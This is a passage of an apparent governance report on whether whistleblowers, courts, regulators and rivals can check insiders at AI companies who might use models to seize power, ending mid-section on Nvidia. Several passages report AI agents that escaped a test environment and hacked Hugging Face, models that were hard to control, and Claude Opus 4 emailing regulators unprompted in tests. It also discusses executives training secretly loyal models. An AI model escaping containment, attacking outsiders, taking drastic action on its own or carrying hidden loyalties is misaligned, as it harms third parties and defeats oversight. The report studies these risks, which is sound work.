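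Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left without signing and said so publicly. He put nearly $2 million in shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Piper's article appeared on Friday 17 May. The next day Sam Altman apologised, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the clause. On 22 May Piper published a second report, based on hundreds of pages of company documents. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company for OpenAI's shares. Those papers let the holding company cancel the shares of a former employee who did not sign a release within 60 days, cancel the vested shares of anyone who was dismissed, and choose who could take part in share sales. Because OpenAI is private, employees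 may wait years for such a sale. When one former employee refused to sign and sought legal advice, the company stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead told him he would not be able to sell them.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that by 23 May OpenAI was writing to former staff, promising not to cancel their shares. OpenAI also released them from the ban on criticizing the company, except where it had agreed not to criticize them either.

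OpenAI dropped the clause without any regulator or court intervening. Its employees were furious, and the company needed them. But it lost little by dropping the clause. Insiders already trying to seize power would lose much more by backing down, so bad press alone would probably not stop them.

Some former employees did not accept Altman's explanation. In April 2025, twelve of them asked to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit. One, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the agreements. OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegation, according to Fortune (2025).

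### The complaint to the SEC

AP (2024) reported that lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the SEC on 1 July 2024 about a formal complaint against OpenAI. The letter alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that employees had to give up the rewards the law offers for such reports. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone who wants to tell the SEC about a possible breach of securities law.

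A month later the Republican senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint. Grassley (2024) asked Altman how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. He gave the company two weeks to answer.

The SEC does not appear to have brought a case against OpenAI, although it has enforced the rule against other companies. It fined J.P. Morgan $18 million in January 2024. In May 2026 it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from reporting, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). SEC investigations are normally confidential, so the agency may have closed an investigation of OpenAI without announcing it. It may also have seen no point in punishing a company that had already dropped the clauses, although in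 2015 it sanctioned the engineering firm KBR after KBR had agreed to drop its own.

### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

Musk sued Altman, OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity he had funded into a business. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and many of these become public when someone files them as evidence.

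They included an email that Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, sent to Musk and Altman on 20 September 2017. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it. The founders were negotiating who would run a new for-profit company. Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most things as well as people can. Futurism quotes him as saying that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship".

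Altman too had lost much of his trust in Sutskever and Brockman during the negotiations, Musk's associate Shivon Zillis wrote in a note cited in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Musk replied to Sutskever's email that it was "the final straw". The power struggle ended with Altman as chief executive, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

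In 2017, OpenAI's founders argued about whether one of them might end up with the kind of control that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described in 2025. The public could not read the argument until November 2024, after Musk had left and OpenAI had become one of the most valuable private companies in the world.

Both sides chose what to publicise. OpenAI responded to Musk's filings by publishing documents about a for-profit company that Musk had registered in September 2017 as OpenAI's proposed new structure. When Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's private diary, OpenAI presented the passage alongside material that it said Musk had left out. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails from both sources, which makes it easier to see what each party omitted.

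In an October 2025 deposition for the lawsuit, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for OpenAI's independent directors in 2023, which accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. The board dismissed Altman that November but told staff and the public only that he had not been "consistently candid". More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had the information and the legal power to act on it, but they failed partly because they kept their reasons from the people whose support they needed. Many of those people also stood to make money from a planned share sale.

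### A verdict about dates

The case went to trial in Oakland in late April 2026. Ruwitch (2026) reported that Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. According to SFist (2026), more documents became public during the three weeks of hearings, including text messages between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg about OpenAI, their common rival.

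On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its duties as a charity also failed. The verdict did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had wronged the charity.

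Courts can therefore expose a great deal without stopping anything. They also depend on a suitable plaintiff. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, so he had something to sue over, and he could afford years of litigation and tolerate some embarrassment. Few people harmed by a secret project would know enough to sue, and a court would take months to order documents from a company that resisted.

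Courts may still become more useful if executives plot with AI models instead of other people. People can plot by word of mouth, but a model has to be given instructions, which leave a record unless somebody turns the logging off. In November 2025, the court in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. A plaintiff with a good reason might similarly get an order for an executive's own sessions, if the company had kept them.

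### Who may speak, and to whom

American law gave OpenAI's former staff little protection in 2024. Sayidali and colleagues explain that no general federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies. Whistleblowers are usually protected only if they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of lawbreaking. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

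Newer rules go further:

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Cover breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Bill introduced in May 2025; not law by August 2026 |
| Who is protected | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff | AI employees; a version attached to the defence bill adds contractors |
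| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |
| Whom they may tell | Managers, colleagues with power to investigate, the state attorney general, federal authorities | The company or the authorities; the public if nobody acts or the danger is imminent | The company, federal agencies, Congress |

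The California law covers few people. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A safety researcher qualifies, but probably not a finance clerk who finds an unexplained computing bill or a technician who sees an unlisted job running on the chips. The law doesn't protect disclosures to reporters, so it would not have protected the people who gave Piper the exit agreements.

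SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern and brief officers and directors every quarter. If the report accuses an officer or director, the company need not share it with that person. This is one of the few provisions that address misconduct by senior leaders, although it relies on another leader taking the report seriously.

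These gaps matter less when the plan is plainly criminal, such as breaking into a ministry's computers, because California's general whistleblower law protects an employee who reports a suspected crime to the authorities. That law helps less earlier on, when an executive has only asked for unmonitored access to a model or restricted a project to a few loyal staff. Both actions are legal and could be innocent. The federal bill would help more at that stage because it would protect a report of a danger that breaks no law, although the employee would still need a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific.

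In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The European rules look the most generous, but European courts enforce them, so they offer little protection to an engineer in San Francisco. The EU's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports through an encrypted website since November 2025.

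Even a good law doesn't make retaliation easy to prove. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely establish which account is true, and that other employees notice this.

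From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures on the reports received under SB 53, which should show whether employees are using the law. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" from that summer, without identifying any. They also complained that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which the companies had lost control of unreleased models.

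### Warnings without documents

AI company employees have become much more willing to speak as a group. The 2024 letter had thirteen signatories. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to the report, these models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse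 but increase the advantage insiders get from the companies' assets. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The Axios report told outsiders something about unreleased models that Anthropic's prospectus, published a month earlier, had not, but it gave them little they could check. Outsiders also had little to check in 2024. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was about a test of Microsoft's Bing search engine, and Microsoft denied it at the time. The exit agreements had a much faster effect because Piper could print the clauses and signatures.

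Others revealed the National Security Agency's surveillance before Edward Snowden did. Hagen recalls that Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, described its cooperation with the agency in 2006, and that two agency employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm. Newspapers reported some of this and Congress took an interest, but little changed until Snowden produced documents. An AI company's employees would likewise need logs or messages to convince anyone that an executive was planning to seize power, and copying those is harder and riskier than talking to a reporter.

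### How many people can keep a secret

The leak formula from Grimes's work on conspiracies shows how much this depends on the number of people who know. Suppose each person has a chance p of talking in any year. The chance that one person stays silent for a year is 1 − p, and the chance that N people all stay silent for t years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N × t times. For small p this is very close to exp(−t × N × p), so the chance that somebody has talked is

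L = 1 − exp(−t × N × p)

Grimes published a slightly different version that limits the rate to one leak a year, but the two give nearly the same result when N × p is small. With his lowest estimate of p, about 4 in a million, a secret that 3,000 people know has a 6% chance of coming out within five years. If 30 people know, the chance is 0.06%.

The value of p is probably far higher at AI companies. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 of the National Security Agency's staff knew about its surveillance programme. If only 300 did, the same calculation would give a p about a hundred times as high. Surveillance staff also risk prison for talking, whereas an AI engineer mostly risks a job and some shares, and other companies are eager to hire. Many AI researchers chose their employer because they worried about what AI might do, and they would presumably object to a coup.

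The exit agreements allow a rough check. Nobody has published how many people knew about the threat to their shares, but suppose it was 100 at any one time. If a leak had become as likely as not after five years, which is how Grimes treated the three scandals, p was about 1.4 in a thousand, roughly 350 times his lowest figure. These are the chances of a leak within five years for that value and for Grimes's two:

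| People who know | p = 4 in a million (PRISM) | p = 2.45 in ten thousand (FBI laboratory) | p = 1.4 in a thousand (exit agreements, if 100 knew) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6% | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 31% | 88% |
| 30 | 0.06% | 4% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.006% | 0.4% | 2% |

These values of p may be too high, because all three secrets did get out and a small circle of insiders would choose its members for loyalty. But Hagen, following the philosopher Dentith, points out that the people who exposed Grimes's three scandals worked nearby and noticed them, but had not taken part. N should therefore also include bystanders who could find out, such as the engineers who maintain a company's usage logs.

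The value of p also depends on what insiders stand to lose by talking. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses an idea of the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" when its members have little to lose and much to gain by revealing it. A stock market listing makes an AI company more defectible because once employees can sell their shares on an exchange, the company can no longer punish them by shutting them out of private sales, as OpenAI threatened to do. Anthropic's staff gained that freedom with the November listing, apart from any temporary limits on selling, while OpenAI's must wait until at least 2027.

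### Fewer people in the room

AI threatens this channel by reducing the number of people who might find out. A hacking campaign or a programme to train secretly loyal models might once have needed hundreds of engineers, some of whom would have worked out what it was for. If AI agents do the work, the executive may need only a few people, or none. Staff at the leading companies already review less than 0.01% of what their AI agents do, so fewer bystanders would also notice.

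A shrinking N calls for Grimes's corrected formula, which adds up the leak rate over the whole period. Suppose the number of people who know falls from 3,000 to 30 over five years, by the same percentage each year, and p is 2.45 in ten thousand. The simple formula with 30 people gives a 4% chance of exposure. The corrected one gives 55%, because it also counts the many people who knew earlier and could have talked.

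Insiders can avoid most of that risk by starting late. In the same example, the chance of a leak is 38% in the first year and about 1% in the fifth. A plan that begins only after the company has automated its research never involves the 3,000 people.

This would remove most of the scrutiny in the worked example. At a p of 2.45 in ten thousand, 3,000 people who know would produce about 0.7 leaks a year, which is also the exposure rate the example assumed for a heavily watched company. Thirty people would produce 0.007. If employees were the only source of exposure, the insiders' chance of success would rise from 0.21 to 0.30, which is what their assets would give them if nobody were watching.

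AI systems might also become witnesses. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to email regulators or reporters when it had the tools to do so, saw clear evidence of serious wrongdoing and had been told to act boldly. Anthropic did not intend this behaviour, and a company has good reasons to discourage it, because a model can misread a situation or be fooled by forged evidence. Thousands of copies of a model are also much less useful as witnesses than thousands of employees. The formula assumes that each person decides independently, but copies with the same training will tend to make the same decision, and an executive who controls that training can influence that decision.

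Automation would also weaken employees who do find out. OpenAI's staff could force the board to take Altman back in 2023 because the company could not run without them, and its dependence on them also helped end the exit agreements six months later. If models did most of the employees' work, executives could ignore a threat to resign.

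## Government reviews of OpenAI: the Microsoft partnership and the 2025 restructuring

Government officials can gain the kind of leverage over a company that OpenAI's staff had in 2023 if the company needs something from them. Two groups of officials reviewed OpenAI between late 2023 and October 2025. Competition authorities studied its partnership with Microsoft, read many confidential documents and ordered no changes. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed its restructuring plan and got the company to drop the most important part.

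### What counts as a merger

Competition authorities review mergers because a company that buys a rival or an important supplier may be able to raise prices or shut out competitors. Their power to review a deal usually depends on how much control the buyer gains and how large the deal is.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence over another company's commercial policy, the next is de facto control, which means being able to decide that policy, and the highest is full legal control. Moving up a level counts as a new merger. For the CMA to review a merger, according to its *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the target's UK turnover must also exceed a threshold, or the two companies together must supply more than 25% of some product or service. The CMA then has four months from the deal,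 or from when it learns the important facts, to start an in-depth investigation.

In the United States, companies must notify the government before large acquisitions, which in 2025 generally meant those worth more than about $126 million. The requirement covers purchases of assets and voting shares, but not non-voting shares. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report, cites press reports that Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. An earlier FTC study counted 616 deals that five big technology companies completed between 2010 and 2019 without having to report them. Of these, 94 exceeded the size threshold but were not reportable for other reasons. The government can still challenge a deal that did not have to be reported, if it learns of it.

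A large company can also get most of what it wants from a start-up without buying it. In 2024 Microsoft licensed Inflection's technology and hired its leaders, Amazon did the same with Adept, and Google did the same with Character.AI. Seven EU countries asked the European Commission to review the Inflection deal. The Commission dropped the case in September 2024, after the EU's highest court ruled that countries cannot refer deals their own merger laws don't cover.

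The CMA took a broader view of what a merger could be, but none of its five AI cases led to an order:

| Deal | CMA's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral, May 2024 | No merger to review | No material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection, September 2024 | A merger, which it allowed | The staff and their know-how counted as a business, but little harm to competition was likely |
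| Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024 | No merger to review | UK turnover and share of supply too small |
| Google and Anthropic, November 2024 | No merger to review | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025 | No merger to review | No move from material influence to de facto control |

The law firm Weil points out that these cases let the CMA consider whether contracts, and not only shares, can give one company material influence over another.

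### Too early in 2019, too late in 2023

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, and both Microsoft and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accept that Microsoft has had material influence over OpenAI since then. The CMA did not investigate at the time because the AI industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft told the CMA about its new agreements with OpenAI, which included another $10 billion of investment. By then it was too late to challenge the 2019 deal, and the CMA again took no action because it thought Microsoft's influence had probably not changed.

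The CMA reconsidered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI after Microsoft helped Sam Altman return to the company in November 2023. By then it had jurisdiction only if Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had increased to de facto control, and it took fifteen months to decide that it had not. Nearly all of that time went to preliminary work. The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that the formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day.

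The CMA learned a good deal from internal documents, which it had the power to demand. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before OpenAI announced Altman's dismissal. Altman might not have got his job back without Microsoft, although OpenAI's staff and executives also played an important part. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. It later gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft used its hold over five critical inputs, but the published decision leaves out most of the details.

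The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI but could not decide its policy. The CMA gave particular weight to changes announced in January 2025, which let OpenAI get more of its computing power from other suppliers. Microsoft had also given up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. The investigation may have encouraged both changes without a ruling, but OpenAI's need for computing power was reason enough to look for other suppliers.

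Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer questions even if it has no merger to review or enforcement case in mind. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It asked for their agreements, details of their influence over each other's products and staffing, and their senior managers' analyses of the deals.

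A year later, FTC staff described partnerships worth $13.75 billion (Microsoft and OpenAI), $8 billion (Amazon and Anthropic) and $2.55 billion (Google and Anthropic). The AI developers had to spend much of this money on their investors' cloud services. The investors also received confidential technical and financial information. The staff drew no conclusions about whether anyone had broken the law, and they redacted many details to protect trade secrets. Ferguson and one other commissioner dissented in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Three days later, President Trump made Ferguson the FTC's chairman.

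Competition authorities have since focused more on other questions than on whether Microsoft controls OpenAI. The European Commission had already concluded in June 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control, and turned to the exclusivity terms. According to BNN Bloomberg (2025), the FTC opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft in November 2024 that includes its AI investments. By autumn 2026 the FTC was also reportedly looking into OpenAI and other developers. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, places this among inquiries about cybersecurity.

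In January 2025, British ministers who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's UK business. Two months later, the government promised to consult on making the material influence test more predictable. There is no sign that the new chair affected the OpenAI decision, but a government can change the authority's priorities.

### A charity for all of humanity

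OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money from investors whose profits would be capped. In Delaware the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that operate in the state, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Either official could have gone to court to stop a restructuring that misused the nonprofit's assets.

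OpenAI first proposed to turn its company into a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit would have given up control but kept a large block of shares. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and financial advisers. In May 2025, after pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations". On 28 October 2025, both attorneys general said they would not object to the revised plan.

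OpenAI had good reasons to compromise. SoftBank was leading a funding round of up to $40 billion, which could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. The old cap on profits would also have made a stock market listing difficult.

### What can still be enforced

California's terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. These are the ones that matter most for insiders:

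| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them | This lasts only while the nonprofit keeps a special class of shares, which its board may give up |
| Safety decisions | Directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | Outsiders rarely see how directors reach a decision |
| Safety committee | A committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards and halt a model's release | Halting a release does not stop the company from using the model internally |
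| Separate directors | The committee's chair and at least one other nonprofit director stay off the company's board | Everyone else may sit on both boards |
| Information | Senior staff are available to meet California officials every quarter | OpenAI supplies the information |
| Big changes | California gets 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or mission | California gets notice but no veto |

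All these terms remain in force, since the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. A court in San Francisco settles any disputes. Terms with a number or a date are the easiest to enforce. OpenAI's promise to keep taking measures to reduce risks to teenagers would be much harder to test in court, because almost any measure might satisfy it.

Bonta's decision not to object also depended on OpenAI having given his office accurate and complete information. If it had not, he could try to reopen the matter, but a judge would probably hesitate to undo the structure of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

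Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit's control would mean much. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called it "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). A year later, *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement, found that only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors did not also sit on the company's board. The second, Paul Christiano, joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, so OpenAI narrowly met this condition.

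### Subpoenas and a lawsuit in 2026

State officials kept investigating OpenAI after the restructuring, although not always over the agreement. Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a group of 42 attorneys general was looking into user safety, data practices and child protection. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

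In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware had also served a subpoena by early November.

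California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

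The complaint's first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. These laws apply to any business, so Bonta did not need the 2025 agreement to sue. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### The power to refuse

The two attorneys general achieved more in 2025 than the competition authorities did, mainly because OpenAI could not safely complete its restructuring while the attorneys general might sue. Microsoft and OpenAI had already completed their deals when the CMA began to investigate, so they could carry on during the investigation.

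The difference also shows in how OpenAI treated the same officials before and after October 2025. During the restructuring, delay hurt OpenAI, so it had a reason to answer questions quickly, but in 2026 delay mostly hurts the investigators. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has been transparent and has published detailed technical reports.

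The attorneys general had other advantages. They were defending a charity's mission, a much broader task than protecting competition. Elon Musk was suing to stop the restructuring, and campaign groups had been writing to both offices. Even so, OpenAI probably would not have given up its first plan if it had been free to go ahead.

Governments have this kind of leverage over few AI companies. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue its directors for neglecting the public benefit. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary listed company. OpenAI now has little need for government approval unless it wants to change the nonprofit's control again.

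### What the reviewers could learn about unreleased models

Competition officials can demand confidential documents, but they ask for those about competition. The CMA defines a company's policy as its behaviour in the marketplace, including its strategy and commercial goals. The FTC asked who influenced decisions about products, prices and staff. An unreleased model adds nothing to a company's share of supply, and neither agency would have had an obvious reason to request the logs of an executive's sessions with one.

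A struggle over who would run OpenAI, one of the most powerful AI companies in the world, prompted the CMA's investigation. The CMA had to determine whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI, and it had no remit to consider whether Altman had too much control. A merger authority can act only if a deal threatens to reduce competition substantially, so other authorities would have to deal with an executive who used a model to seize power without affecting prices or customers.

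Microsoft may have seen more than either authority. FTC staff found that partners could share engineers, and that cloud companies received data on how well models performed and how much computing power their developers would need. Fortune (2025) reports that under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until experts verify that OpenAI has built AGI, whichever comes first. A cloud provider might therefore notice an unexplained project. But Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI's success and supported Altman in 2023, so it might prefer to raise any suspicion privately.

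The 2025 agreement with the attorneys general came closer to addressing insiders' advantage. It allows the chair of the safety committee to attend the company's board meetings and receive everything the directors regularly see. The nonprofit can also use OpenAI's advanced research, models and staff free of charge when it reasonably needs them for its mission. People with access to the same models as the executives could, in principle, check for hidden loyalties or misuse. But almost all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, and the agreement does not require anyone to carry out these checks.

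California's lawsuit concerns experimental models, and the state has learned from OpenAI roughly how often the company lost control of them. But the investigation began because another company noticed that the agents had attacked it. A hacking campaign ordered by an executive could prompt an investigation in the same way, but not while the executive was still using a model to plan the campaign or to train its successor to be secretly loyal, because nobody outside the company would yet have been harmed.

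### Rivals as a check

Antitrust may still protect against insiders indirectly, by keeping several AI companies independent. If three companies have similar models, insiders at one have less of an advantage. The other two can help a government defend itself, find the software flaws an attacker could use, and offer jobs to employees who leave in protest. Rivalry between suppliers was also part of Davidson's explanation for why arms manufacturers haven't carried out takeovers.

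Rivals also watch each other and complain to officials. In December 2024 Meta urged Bonta to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, according to The Markup (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI asked the same two attorneys general to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior". Rivals complain out of self-interest, but they understand the industry and can afford good lawyers. They can also act without waiting for officials, as Binance did with FTX.

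In the worked example, competition would mainly lower q, the chance that the insiders' assets would be enough. If it cut q from 0.3 to 0.1, the insiders' chance of success would fall from 0.21 to 0.07. For scrutiny alone to have the same effect, the exposure rate would have to rise from 0.7 to about 2.9 a year.

But three companies also have three groups of insiders. If all three groups tried and each had a 0.07 chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 0.20, almost the same as with a single company. Competition helps here only if it reduces each group's chance by a larger factor than it multiplies the number of groups. The calculation somewhat understates the benefit of competition because it treats the attempts as independent. In reality the groups would probably get in each other's way, and fear of a rival might stop some people from trying.

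Competition also encourages companies to hurry, which leaves them less time to check what their own executives and models are doing. California alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

The companies can check one another only while they are close in ability and reasonably independent. Partnerships weaken that independence. Amazon and Google, for example, each fund Anthropic while developing their own models. FTC staff warned that such deals could also make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers. An authority that blocked a harmful partnership on ordinary competition grounds might therefore also make a seizure of power harder. But competition law does not forbid a company from getting ahead through better research. If one company's unreleased models sped up its work so much that rivals could not keep up, a competition authority might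 have no legal grounds to intervene.

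## A hearing before Congress: Nvidia and Jensen Huang in 2026

A congressional committee can investigate almost any subject on which Congress could pass a law, so it can question a company without waiting for a merger or a lawsuit. In December 2026, House and Senate committees questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train and run most of the world's leading AI models. Huang acknowledged under oath that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China. By then he had resigned over a related scandal and returned to his job after pressure from President Trump.

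### The missing chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers get around the rules by having a company in another country, often in South-East Asia, buy the chips and forward them to China. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China this way in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

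One suspected route for smuggling Nvidia chips into China ran through Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. The New York Times' *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026) reports that some of Megaspeed's many Nvidia chips went to South-East Asian data centres serving Chinese companies such as Alibaba, and that US officials suspect smugglers took others to China. The Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

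Jensen Huang had an affair with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. People familiar with US intelligence told The New York Times that she was in contact with an officer of China's main spy agency from spring 2025 to autumn 2026. He disputes that she is an intelligence asset and denies giving her confidential information.

Before the public knew, President Trump's advisers told him at least twice about her links to the agency and her relationship with Huang, according to The New York Times. Both times he played down the concerns and made clear he did not want to intervene. Nobody in the government gave Huang the usual warning for people a foreign spy may be targeting.

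### Eleven days out of office

Nvidia's press releases and a report by Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, give most of the dates that follow:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 8 November | The New York Times reported the relationship and the suspected link to Chinese intelligence |
| 8 November | Huang apologised to staff for the affair; the board opened an investigation but declared its confidence in him |
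| 12 November | Huang resigned after a further report, about an affair with a subordinate |
| 17 November | The board set up a committee on national security and export controls |
| About 18 November | Huang offered to return, and the board said it did not intend to reinstate him |
| 22 November | Trump publicly called for his return |
| 23 November | The board voted unanimously to reinstate him |
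| 1 December | House members questioned him in private for more than 11 hours |
| 3 December | He testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee |

Reporters brought about the resignation. The board had stood by Huang after the first report and lost him four days later, after the second.

Nvidia said it reinstated Huang because talks with him had satisfied the board about his candour and "input from senior levels of the United States government" had convinced it that his return posed no security risk. Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026), which relays other outlets' reporting, Vice President JD Vance worked to get the board assurances that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat and that he was not facing criminal charges.

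Investors also wanted him back. Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher on the news, adding about $1 trillion to the company's value. Some of that gain may have reflected relief that the government was on Nvidia's side. But directors, who owe a duty to shareholders, would have found it hard to resist both the president and a gain of that size. Huamani and Madhani compare the episode to Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI's staff forced that reversal by threatening to leave, and some Nvidia employees signed a petition for Huang.

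The board is continuing some of the work it started. Its independent directors are still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service targeted Huang, and Nvidia is looking for its first chief compliance officer.

### Cleared without an investigation

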